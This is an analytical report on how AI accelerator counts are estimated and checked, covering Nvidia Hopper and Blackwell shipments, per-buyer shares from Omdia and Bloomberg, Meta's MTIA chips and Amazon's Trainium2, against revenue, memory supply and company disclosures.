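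Analysts can check a chip count against memory sales by multiplying the number of chips by the gigabytes of HBM in each and the price per gigabyte, then comparing the total with memory makers' HBM sales. The amount of HBM varies by chip. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB, so the same memory supply is enough for 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s.

Memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately, so Epoch estimates one supplier's HBM revenue for each quarter and divides it by the research firm Counterpoint's estimate of that supplier's market share. If a supplier earned $4 billion and had half the market, the whole market would be worth $8 billion. It would be worth $8.9 billion if the share were 45%, and $7.3 billion if it were 55%. Epoch has more confidence in the annual totals than in the quarterly ones. For 2025, the memory maker Micron put the market at about $35 billion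 and Goldman Sachs put it at $36 billion.

Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. If the supply figures are right and the product mix is unchanged, the HBM supply would have allowed the four companies to make at most 11% more chips than Epoch estimates. The supply data don't set a similar lower limit, because if the companies made fewer chips, the remaining supply could have gone to other buyers or unused. The data are therefore more useful for detecting overcounts than undercounts. TSMC's capacity for making logic sets no useful limit, since the four companies used only about 10% of it.

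### Adding a margin to production cost

When a chip has no reliable published price, an analyst can estimate one from what the chip costs to make:

P = C / (1 − m)

where C is the production cost and m is the gross margin, the fraction of the price left after that cost. The analyst then divides revenue by the estimated price, as in the first method.

Epoch AI added up the costs of the logic, memory, packaging and smaller components in Nvidia's B200 and estimated a total of about $6,400 per chip. A margin of 75% gives a price of $25,600, and a margin of 80% gives $32,000. The cost could be from $5,700 to $7,300, which widens the price range to between $22,800 and $36,500. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could represent between 274,000 and 439,000 chips.

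The margin is the weakest input, because a five-point difference changes the estimated price by a quarter. Component prices usually matter less. The increase described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* would raise the cost of an average AI chip by about 3%, since packaging accounted for 16% of component spending in Epoch's 2025 figures. Epoch considers this method less credible than using financial reports, at least for the B200. The method is mainly used for own-design chips.

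The method is more reliable for unsold chips, because companies value their inventory at cost and the analyst doesn't need to guess a profit margin. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the chip's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as separate reports of how many were affected. The match is good evidence for the cost estimate, though only for this chip.

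### When agreement proves little

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*, Omdia calculated the 900 tons from the number of chips it believed Nvidia had shipped. Dividing that weight by 3 kg per chip is therefore not an independent estimate, since it only recovers the 300,000 chips Omdia started with.

The article also argues that 3 kg is too heavy. If 80% of the chips were 2 kg modules and 20% were 1.2 kg cards, the average would be 1.84 kg, and the 300,000 chips would weigh about 550 tons instead of 900. Dividing 900 tons by 1.84 kg would give 489,000 chips, but that would wrongly treat the 900 tons as a measurement. An independent estimate would need a measured weight, for example from freight records.

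More conventional comparisons can be circular too. Epoch estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, then converts them into the number of CoWoS wafers needed. Its estimate for 2024 is 187,000 wafers, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. Epoch presents such matches as support for its method, but JP Morgan's method isn't public. If the bank also started from Nvidia's revenue and used similar prices, the two estimates would agree even if the prices were wrong. For example, if both used prices that were 10% too high, both would give about 9% too few chips.

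Capital spending may not be separate evidence, even though it comes from the buyers' accounts. Taking 43% of Omdia's $229 billion gives $98 billion, which is within 4% of the $102.3 billion that Nvidia reported for computing products in its fiscal year ending January 2025. Omdia's analysts may therefore have chosen the 43% to fit Nvidia's accounts. Even if they reached it independently, turning dollars into chips still requires a price, so a mistaken price would affect this method and the revenue method in the same way.

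The capacity estimates overlap as well. TrendForce took its range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers from a Taiwanese newspaper, which attributed the forecast to institutional investors. Mizuho's old and new estimates exactly match the two ends of that range, so the newspaper's figures and TechNews' report on Mizuho may come partly from the same analysts. Epoch's quarterly HBM figures for 2025 add up to $35.1 billion, almost the same as Micron's annual total, but Epoch checked its figures against that total when building them.

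Agreement between estimates is more informative when the data come from different companies and the calculations don't rely on the same assumptions. If a chip count based on Nvidia's revenue would require more memory than the memory makers sold, at least one of the estimates is wrong. A chip count disclosed by Nvidia is a stronger test because it requires no assumptions about prices, servers or wafers.

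## How close do estimates of Nvidia's sales come, in total and by buyer?

In October 2025, Jensen Huang said in Washington how many GPUs Nvidia had shipped outside China from its two latest generations. Epoch AI's estimates are 7.5% higher than his figure for one generation and 15% lower for the other. Estimates of what each customer bought are harder to check because the largest buyers rarely state how many Nvidia chips they have.

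### The October 2025 totals

Huang's figures were 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwell dies, or 3 million packages. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages for the same period.

| | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +7.5% |
| Blackwell (packages) | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
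| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Computing power (H100e) | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell package as 2.5 H100e, the approximate ratio that Epoch AI uses for a large data centre in Texas. The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, but less so in computing power, because the model undercounts the faster chip.

Rounding can explain the Hopper difference, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell difference. Epoch's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million.

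Huang's wording leaves some doubt about which sales the two counts cover. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he first says the figures exclude China and Asia, then says they exclude China. Epoch assumes that he excluded only China. If he also excluded the rest of Asia, Nvidia shipped more than 7 million chips outside China and the model's Blackwell shortfall is larger. Huang also said that 4 million was Hopper's total for its "entire life", although Nvidia was still selling some Hopper chips, so the figure may include a few sales that the company expected later in the year.

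### Why the Hopper revenue doesn't match

Nvidia said in a presentation that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), which misprints the count as 4 billion. Epoch AI estimated about $126 billion, excluding networking, by multiplying Nvidia's computing revenue in each quarter by Hopper's estimated share. That share was about 80% in 2023 and 2024 and 15–20% in the first half of 2025.

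$126 billion would buy 5 million Hoppers at $25,000 each, the average price implied by Nvidia's figures, or 4.2 million at $30,000. A count of exactly 4 million would require an average price of $31,500, which is above Epoch's central estimate for each of the three main sales years ($30,700 in 2023, $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025). So either Hoppers cost more than most reports indicated, or some of the $126 billion came from other products.

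Epoch considers several possible explanations:

- Both of Nvidia's figures are round numbers, so $100 billion could stand for a somewhat larger amount.
- Nvidia sold some of its GPUs inside complete servers. A 2023 article estimated that these servers brought in 20% of data-centre revenue, which would put the parts other than GPUs at less than 10%. Huang's total should arguably include this revenue too.
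- Some of the revenue may belong to the L40, but its sales would have to be close to $20 billion to fill most of the gap.
- The model may assign too little revenue to the older A100 or to Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific.
- Software and other small items may account for more of the computing revenue than Epoch assumes.

The gap could be wider if the $100 billion for Hopper included networking products. Nvidia later clarified that a separate forecast, $500 billion for Blackwell and its successor Rubin, did include them, Wccftech reported. If networking made up 18% of the Hopper figure, the chips would have brought in only $82 billion, or $20,500 each. That is near the bottom of the price range that SemiAnalysis reported for the H100 in September 2024, after Nvidia had cut prices.

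### A bug fix and a price adjustment

Epoch AI's Hopper estimate is no longer a fully independent test of its method. In January 2026 Epoch found that its code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's count. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative total ended up almost unchanged.

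Epoch AI now uses price ranges of $25,000–32,000 for 2024 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025. Most reports from those years put the H100 in the low to mid $20,000s. Epoch AI says it went higher because some revenue may have come from servers and because of the count Huang disclosed. The adjustment was sensible, since a disclosed count is better evidence than a reported price, but it means that the close match for Hopper is partly a result of using Huang's count to set the prices.

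A rough calculation suggests that, without the disclosure, an analyst who relied on the price reports could easily have overestimated Hopper shipments by 20%. SemiAnalysis listed $24,000 as the average price of both the H100 and the H200 in 2024. Dividing the whole $126 billion by that price gives 5.25 million chips, 31% more than Huang's count. The likely error is smaller because buyers probably paid more per chip in 2023.

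### The Blackwell shortfall

Epoch describes no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the 15% shortfall is probably a better guide to how accurate the method is when no count is available.

The most likely cause is that the model's prices are too high. The 2.54 million chips in the model would have brought in about $100 billion at the midpoints of Epoch's price ranges, which are about $37,200 for a B200 and $43,200 for the newer B300. If Nvidia earned that revenue from 3 million chips, the average price was $33,400. This is near the bottom of the model's range for the B200 ($33,000–42,000) and below its range for the B300 ($38,000–49,000).

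The price of a Blackwell chip is hard to isolate because Nvidia sells most of them in 72-chip racks. A rack's price includes networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and may include parts from other manufacturers. Epoch lowered the rack prices to allow for this but had no exact breakdown of the costs. HSBC's estimate of $2.6 million per rack comes to about $36,000 per chip before deductions, so an average of $33,400 is plausible. Sales of the cheaper B100, or of B200s outside the racks, would also lower the average.

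Revenue assigned to the wrong generation could explain part of the shortfall. Moving $7.7 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would remove about 300,000 Hoppers at the model's 2025 price and add about 195,000 Blackwells. This would eliminate the Hopper difference and 42% of the Blackwell difference. But Nvidia's comments allow only a limited shift. For example, the company said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

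The shortfall may also affect Epoch's later estimates. Epoch calculated how much text the newest chips could generate using a total of 3.4 million Blackwells sold by the end of 2025. If that total is still missing the same 460,000 chips, it should be nearer 3.9 million, and the calculated text output should be about 14% higher.

### What Nvidia has disclosed since

Nvidia's main sales disclosures in 2026 have been in dollars. In March, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027, according to Nvidia (2026). The forecast covers Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares it with the $500 billion in orders through 2026 that he announced the previous October.

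The October forecast included a chip count, which CRN reports as 20 million GPUs, or 10 million packages. The average price would be $50,000 per package with networking, or about $41,000 without it if networking accounts for 18% of the total. The $1 trillion forecast didn't include a chip count. It would represent 20 million packages at $50,000 each, or fewer than 17 million at $60,000.

Unit estimates based on quarterly revenue also depend on the assumed price. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If 80% came from computing products, that would be 2.2 million packages at $40,000 each, or 1.7 million at $50,000. Nvidia had begun shipping its Vera Rubin racks, so an average based on Blackwell prices may already be out of date.

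Revenue-based estimates also depend on the accuracy of Nvidia's accounts. Hürriyet Daily News, citing American media, reports in *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has opened an inquiry into the company's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage, its focus isn't public, and it could end without charges. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, reports that questions about the accounts persist after Huang's resignation and return. If Nvidia had to restate its revenue, every chip count derived from it would change in proportion.

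### Omdia's counts by buyer

The most widely quoted estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips come from Omdia. The NZ Herald gives Omdia's 2024 figures for six companies, and Epoch AI adds a figure for Oracle. Epoch also reports Bloomberg analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each of four companies.

| Buyer | Omdia's count for 2024 | Omdia's count rescaled to a share of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg's share of Nvidia's revenue |
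|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | – |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | – | – |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | – | – |

The figures for the five American companies count Hopper chips, but those for ByteDance and Tencent include the less powerful H20, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable in computing power. If all of ByteDance's 230,000 chips were H20s, they would equal about 35,000 H100e, less than a sixth of Meta's total.

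On a slide at its March conference, Nvidia (2025) counted 1.3 million Hoppers in 2024 for the four largest American cloud providers. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), Huang names them as Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, Google and Oracle, and stresses that the count covers "just those four". Omdia's estimates for the same companies add up to 975,000, which is 25% lower.

Timing may explain some of the difference, because Omdia's estimates appeared in late 2024, before the year ended. If they covered only the first nine months, purchases at the same rate would have reached 1.3 million by the end of the year. But the newspaper presented them as figures for the year, so readers would have had no reason to increase them by a third.

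Nvidia's count may also include chips it hadn't yet delivered. The same slide's Blackwell figure equals 1.8 million packages, which NBC Miami (2025) reported as purchases. At $37,000 each, they would have cost about $67 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue through January was only $11 billion, and its computing revenue for the whole next quarter was about $35 billion, so the Blackwell number must be mostly undelivered orders. Huang introduced the slide as showing "Hopper shipments", but if the Hopper number also includes some undelivered orders, Omdia undercounted by less than 25%.

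Epoch AI's 2024 total fits Nvidia's count of 1.3 million better. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers that year, so 1.3 million would be 48% of them. That is close to the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia attributed to cloud providers, which was roughly 45% in the quarter ending July 2024 and about 50%, for large cloud providers, in the quarter ending January 2025.

Epoch's total fits slightly less well after an adjustment for China. Chinese customers accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, and the four cloud companies had no need for the H20. The cloud companies' share of chips sold outside China would then be about 52–57%, which implies total Hopper sales of 2.3 to 2.5 million. That would make Epoch's total 8–19% too high, in the same direction as the Hopper difference in October 2025.

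Epoch also notes that Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total 2024 chip sales was significantly lower than its own, and suggests that Omdia may have counted only part of the year. The cloud count supports Epoch's higher estimate.

### How Epoch turns the counts into shares

Epoch uses only the proportions between buyers in Omdia's estimates, so its result doesn't depend on whether Omdia's chip counts are too high or too low overall. Omdia's estimates for five American buyers add up to 1,199,000 chips. Epoch treats these chips as 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a share it chose to match Bloomberg's total with an allowance for Oracle. Microsoft's 485,000 chips then correspond to 485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45%, or about 18% of Nvidia's revenue.

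The similar size of the two sets of percentages isn't evidence that Omdia counted the right number of chips, because the 45% comes mainly from Bloomberg. A fairer comparison is each company's share of the total for the four companies that both firms cover. Microsoft has 45% of the chips in Omdia's estimates and 46% of the revenue in Bloomberg's, Meta has 21% and 22%, Amazon has 18% in both, and Google has 16% and 14%. The ranking is the same, and no share differs by more than about two percentage points.

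The smaller buyers' estimated shares are less stable. In August 2024, Bloomberg's analysts put Google at 7% of Nvidia's revenue and Amazon at 6%. By January 2025, they had Google at 5.6% and Amazon at 7.5%. Much of that change may come from revised estimates, because both sets of figures describe purchases that had largely taken place by summer 2024.

Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming chips, which cloud companies have little reason to buy in bulk. Epoch therefore converts the buyers' shares of total revenue to shares of data-centre revenue, which made up about 88% of the total in 2024. Microsoft's share rises from 19% to 21% after rounding, Meta's becomes 11%, and Amazon's and Google's become 8% each.

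Large buyers also tend to get lower prices, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. Epoch corrects for this with the factor

f = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

where h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5–10%. If hyperscalers make up half the market, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of the revenue would buy about 22% of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the revenue shares.

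### Checks against Nvidia's statements and capital spending

In Epoch's synthesis, Microsoft, Amazon and Google account for 37% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue, and Oracle for roughly another 5%. The total of about 42% is somewhat below the 45–50% that Nvidia itself attributed to cloud companies.

In 2025 the discrepancy was larger, because Nvidia repeatedly put large cloud providers' share at about 50%. To reduce it, Epoch AI raised Amazon's and Google's shares by about two percentage points each and attributed part of the remaining increase to Oracle. Other allocations would fit Nvidia's statements equally well. If Google's share were three points lower and Oracle's three points higher, the total would be the same, but Google would have a third fewer Nvidia chips than Epoch estimates.

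Epoch's account of these changes isn't entirely consistent. Epoch says it moved Amazon up a further percentage point and Google down one to follow Bloomberg's latest figures. Together, the changes would take Amazon from 8% to 11% and Google from 8% to 9%, but the summary gives about 9% for both.

Capital spending is a more useful check for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. Multiplying a buyer's estimated share by Nvidia's data-centre revenue gives the amount it would have paid Nvidia, which can be compared with its total spending on buildings and equipment. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion. With an 11% share, Meta would have paid Nvidia about $22 billion, or 31% of its $72 billion in capital spending; with a 13% share, it would have paid about $26 billion, or 36%.

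Epoch found that if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. This seemed unlikely when AI was driving the growth in Meta's spending, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. But when it estimated Nvidia purchases from capital spending instead, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch considers both sets of figures plausible. Comparing estimates with capital spending can therefore rule out very large errors, but it can't determine whether Meta's share is 11% or 13%, and the higher figure gives Meta 18% more chips.

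The test is even weaker for Google and Amazon. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, but $12 billion to $13 billion of this went to TPUs and a good deal more to the data centres around them. Amazon had the highest capital spending of any hyperscaler, but a large minority went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Media reports of large orders give a rough minimum for Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's sales. In January 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Each $10 billion order would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, although some buyers later cancelled or delayed orders because the racks overheated. Epoch thinks Amazon's and Google's shares each probably stayed between 5% and 15%, a range whose upper end is three times its lower end.

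### Did Meta plan to buy 350,000 H100s or to own them?

Meta is one of the few large buyers to have published a figure for its Nvidia chips. On 18 January 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Instagram that the company's infrastructure would include "350,000 H100s by the end of this year", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Including other GPUs, he expected the total to be equivalent to almost 600,000 H100s.

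Some readers took the number to mean planned purchases. TechPowerUp wrote in *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024) that Meta would add 350,000 H100s to its existing GPUs. Epoch AI also treats the statement as a purchase plan, but uses a figure of 340,000 Hoppers. It calculates that Meta would have bought 12.5% of the Hoppers sold in 2024.

Zuckerberg's other remarks that day indicate that the number was instead Meta's planned stock of H100s at year-end, including those it already had. In an accompanying video, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), he said that by year-end "we're going to have around 350,000 Nvidia H100s". Reuters (2024) reported that Meta planned to have that many by the end of the year, and Fortune (2024) described them as chips that would be online in its data centres. In March, an engineering article by Meta (2024) described an infrastructure build-out that would include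 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

Omdia had put Meta's 2023 purchases at 150,000 H100s, so Meta needed about 200,000 more to reach its goal of 350,000. Omdia's 2024 estimate of 224,000 is 12% above that. If Meta had instead planned to buy all 350,000 in 2024, Omdia's estimate would have been 36% too low.

This supports Omdia moderately well. The 150,000 is also Omdia's estimate, so the comparison mainly tests its estimates of Meta's purchases over the two years combined, which total 374,000, compared with Meta's planned 350,000. Omdia's 2024 figure covers all Hoppers, including H200s, while Zuckerberg mentioned only H100s. Meta may also have bought chips late in the year that weren't running by December, and it never confirmed whether it had reached its goal.

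Read correctly, the statement doesn't support a Meta share as high as 12.5%. If Meta bought 200,000 of the 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024, its share was 7.4%. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 would make it 8.3%. Epoch's main estimate of 11% relies on the shares analysts assigned to each buyer. It implies that Meta bought about 297,000 Hoppers, almost 100,000 more than it needed to meet its plan. Meta may have exceeded its plan, or the analysts may have overestimated its share.

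Omdia's undercount also seems to have varied between buyers. Its figures for the four cloud companies would have to rise by a third to match Nvidia's count. Raising Meta's figure by a third would give it 299,000 Hoppers in 2024, well above what its plan required. Forecasters therefore shouldn't correct all of Omdia's buyer figures by the same percentage.

### Why estimates for single buyers are weaker

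Nvidia publishes its revenue, which limits how wrong an estimate of its total sales can be. Estimates for a single buyer can be further off, because an analyst can assign too many chips to one company and too few to another without changing the total.

Even Nvidia has to estimate its final customers' purchases. It sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which pass them on to the companies that use them. According to its annual report, Nvidia estimates these indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It also records revenue when the server maker receives the chips, so chips counted in one quarter's revenue may reach a cloud company in the next.

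There is better evidence for some smaller buyers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024. The increase of 197,000 is almost the same as Omdia's estimate for Amazon, a much larger company. Both numbers could be right, because CoreWeave specialises in Nvidia chips while Amazon also installs its own, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that Omdia's cloud figures were low.

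There is less evidence about Oracle's purchases than about those of the other four hyperscalers. For 2024, Epoch AI found only Omdia's estimate of 125,000 Hoppers. The main earlier evidence is Nvidia's announcement in October 2022 that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s. For 2025, Epoch worked mostly from capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, around half as much as Meta, which would suggest a 6% share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch raised this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of its capital budget on equipment.

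Epoch checked the result against Oracle's largest project, a data centre in Abilene, Texas, which had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025. A share of 7–8% would mean Oracle had bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters, so about half would have gone to Abilene. Half is plausible, but so are 40% and 60%, so Oracle could have bought anywhere from about 420,000 to 625,000 H100e.

Press reports about the Abilene site don't help much. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s there, or $100,000 per chip. GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking, so the budget probably covered other equipment or more chips.

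The estimates for all five companies are less certain after 2024 because Epoch had no newer analyst breakdown. It extended the 2024 shares using capital spending, press reports and Nvidia's comments. Nvidia said its five largest cloud and internet customers made up slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, so Epoch reduced every company's share for that quarter to bring the total to 53%. The actual change in each company's share could have been quite different.

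Nvidia has since begun to report sales to large customers in dollars. These figures are more precise than its earlier statements but may not be comparable with them. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises the results for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category brought in $60.1 billion, or 56% of data-centre revenue. The remaining $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, came from other AI clouds, industry and enterprises.

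These growth rates imply that data-centre revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $51.2 billion, with $35.1 billion from Hyperscale and $16.1 billion from the smaller category. In the following quarter, data-centre revenue rose by 22% to about $62.5 billion, and "slightly over 50%" of that would be roughly $33 billion. Nvidia said at the time that hyperscaler revenue had increased, but these numbers would mean it had fallen. The new category therefore probably includes more companies than the original five, and a forecaster who applied its 56% to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle would overestimate how many chips they bought.

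## How reliable are counts of the chips that cloud companies design for themselves?

Chips that cloud companies design for themselves are harder to count than Nvidia's, because the companies usually install them in their own data centres and have no sales revenue to report. Amazon publishes an annual revenue rate of over $10 billion, but this combines Trainium with its general-purpose Graviton processor (Amazon, 2026). Amazon also earns its Trainium revenue by renting the chips out, so dividing that revenue by a purchase price wouldn't give the number of chips.

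Trainium3 may soon have a market price, because Amazon will start selling it to outside buyers in 2027, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). For now, analysts estimate counts of custom chips from payments to the suppliers that help make them, TSMC's packaging orders and the data centres that house the chips. Supplier payments are most useful for Google and Meta, which both work with Broadcom. Amazon's partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

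The most widely quoted counts come from the December 2024 Financial Times article that also gave Omdia's estimates of Nvidia purchases. The NZ Herald's version doesn't name a source for the counts of the companies' own chips, but Epoch AI attributes Amazon's count to Omdia, and heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* lists them all alongside Omdia's other figures. The table also includes AMD's MI300, which competes with the H100.

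| Company | Own-design chips, 2024 | Nvidia Hoppers | AMD MI300s | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 1,500,000 | 224,000 | 173,000 | 1,897,000 |
| Google | 1,500,000 | 169,000 | – | 1,669,000 |
| Amazon | 1,300,000 | 196,000 | – | 1,496,000 |
| Microsoft | 200,000 | 485,000 | 96,000 | 781,000 |
| All four | 4,500,000 | 1,074,000 | 269,000 | 5,843,000 |

Chips that cloud companies design for themselves make up 77% of the total. Their share of the computing power is smaller, because all of them were slower than a Hopper.

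### Meta's 1.5 million chips

Meta's chip is the MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). Early versions mostly ran the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), the company had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them by March 2026. That total should be higher than the number for 2024 alone, because it covers every MTIA chip since the first generation appeared in 2023, including any that Meta added in the 14 months after Omdia's period ended. Omdia's figure was more than 50% too high if Meta's total was just under a million, and three times the total if it was 500,000.

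The two figures are hard to reconcile. Meta may have counted only chips still in service, but it would then have had to retire more than 500,000 within about three years of the first generation's debut. It may have counted only chips used for inference (running finished models), since a second announcement described the chips as running "inference workloads". But Meta began using MTIA for training only with the later MTIA 300, so it is unlikely to have had many MTIA chips for other uses in 2024. Omdia may have counted orders instead of deployments, but most chips ordered in 2024 should have been running by March 2026. Meta was also promoting its chip programme, and would probably have written "more than a million" if that were true.

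Alternatively, 1.5 million may have been the total for Google and Meta together, and a reporter added "each" by mistake. If Meta had 400,000, Google would have had 1.1 million. Epoch estimates that Google paid Broadcom $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024, which would be $6,400 to $6,800 per chip. That is more than Epoch's central price for the most expensive TPU on sale that year, so this explanation is unlikely too.

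Meta's payments to Broadcom also suggest a lower count. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, according to Fintool, a financial data service. If all of that had been spent on 1.5 million chips, each would have cost about $660. The price per chip would be even lower in practice, because the payments also covered engineering and design services.

Google paid an estimated $1,700 to $3,200 for each inference-only v4i, the cheapest TPU in Epoch's data. At those prices, $987 million would buy between 308,000 and 581,000 chips, which fits Meta's statement. The early MTIA chips may have been cheaper than the v4i. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Meta moved to CoWoS packaging only with the MTIA 300, so the earlier chips probably had no HBM. But if Broadcom earned the same 50–65% margin that Epoch assumes for TPUs, a price of $660 would leave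 only $230 to $330 to make each chip, while the v4i cost at least $700 to make.

Meta could have paid for some of the 2024 chips a year earlier. *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023* (Deka, 2024). Adding that brings the total to about $1.49 billion, or $990 per chip for 1.5 million chips, which is still well below the v4i's price. Meta could also have bought parts of the chip directly from other suppliers. That would weaken the argument from price, but it wouldn't explain Meta's own count. Omdia's figure was therefore almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of two to five.

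This check may not be available in future. Meta disclosed the payments because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board, and Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported in April that he was leaving. But packaging orders should become more informative as Meta moves to chips that use CoWoS.

For 2024, the error has only a small effect on total computing power. Epoch describes both early MTIA chips as a small fraction of an H100. If each was about as fast as Nvidia's H20, at 0.15 H100e, overcounting by a million chips would add 150,000 H100e. The same overcount would matter more for newer, much faster models. Tom's Hardware gives the MTIA 400 a peak speed of 6,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 3 H100e, so a million extra chips would add about 3 million H100e.

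### Does Dell'Oro's total support Omdia's?

Dell'Oro seems to support Omdia's figures. It announced in December 2024 that the same four companies were "set to deploy over 5 million AI training-capable accelerators" that year, which is consistent with Omdia's sum of 5.84 million. The headline of Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2024) makes the match look closer than it is, because it omits "over" and "training-capable" and describes the chips as already deployed.

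The missing words matter because many of the chips in Omdia's sum weren't designed for training. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, from late 2025, names only Google and Amazon as having widely deployed their own training chips. Removing Meta's and Microsoft's own chips reduces Omdia's sum to 4.14 million. Amazon's 1.3 million also includes Inferentia, a chip for running models. Epoch infers that about a million of the 1.3 million could have been Inferentia or the first-generation Trainium. If that million were all Inferentia, the sum would fall to 3.14 million.

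On a strict definition, then, the two firms disagree by at least 860,000 chips. Dell'Oro may have used a looser definition, since a chip sold mainly for inference may still be able to train a model. It may also have counted Nvidia chips other than Hoppers, which Omdia's figures for these companies leave out. More Nvidia chips could then make up for fewer own-design ones.

Meta's disclosure makes the agreement look even less meaningful. Without any MTIA chips, Omdia's sum is 4.34 million, so Meta would need to have deployed at least 657,000 to bring it back to 5 million. That is possible but above the range estimated from its payments to Broadcom. If Meta deployed 400,000 in 2024, the corrected sum is 4.74 million, which no longer matches Dell'Oro's total. Both firms also follow the server supply chain and may have heard the same inflated estimate for MTIA. The agreement is therefore weak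 evidence for the four-company total and almost no evidence for any one company's count.

### Amazon: from buildings to chips

Amazon's Trainium2 provides the clearest test of an estimate for a chip that a cloud company designed itself. Epoch published an estimate of about 2.5 million chips in early January 2026, and Amazon reported 1.4 million about a month later. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch adopted the lower number in March. The original estimate was 79% too high, by about 730,000 H100e.

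Epoch had started from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips were running at two sites, then scaled up to Amazon's total:

N = D / (r × a)

where D is the number of Trainium2 chips at the two sites, r is those sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and a is Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips.

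A later version of the model puts 714,000 chips at the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. It uses assumed ranges of 70% to 85% for r and 60% to 90% for a. The total is 1.35 million chips with both shares at the top of their ranges, and 2.46 million, close to Epoch's first estimate, with both at the bottom. The model's central result is 1.9 million, still 36% above Amazon's count.

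Epoch described the value of a as a "rough guess", and its count of the chips at the two sites may also have been wrong. In October 2025, Amazon said Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and in February 2026 it gave the number as "500,000+". Epoch's estimate for the two sites was about twice that. Amazon may have been counting only the Indiana site, or repeating an old figure, since it had planned to reach a million by the end of 2025.

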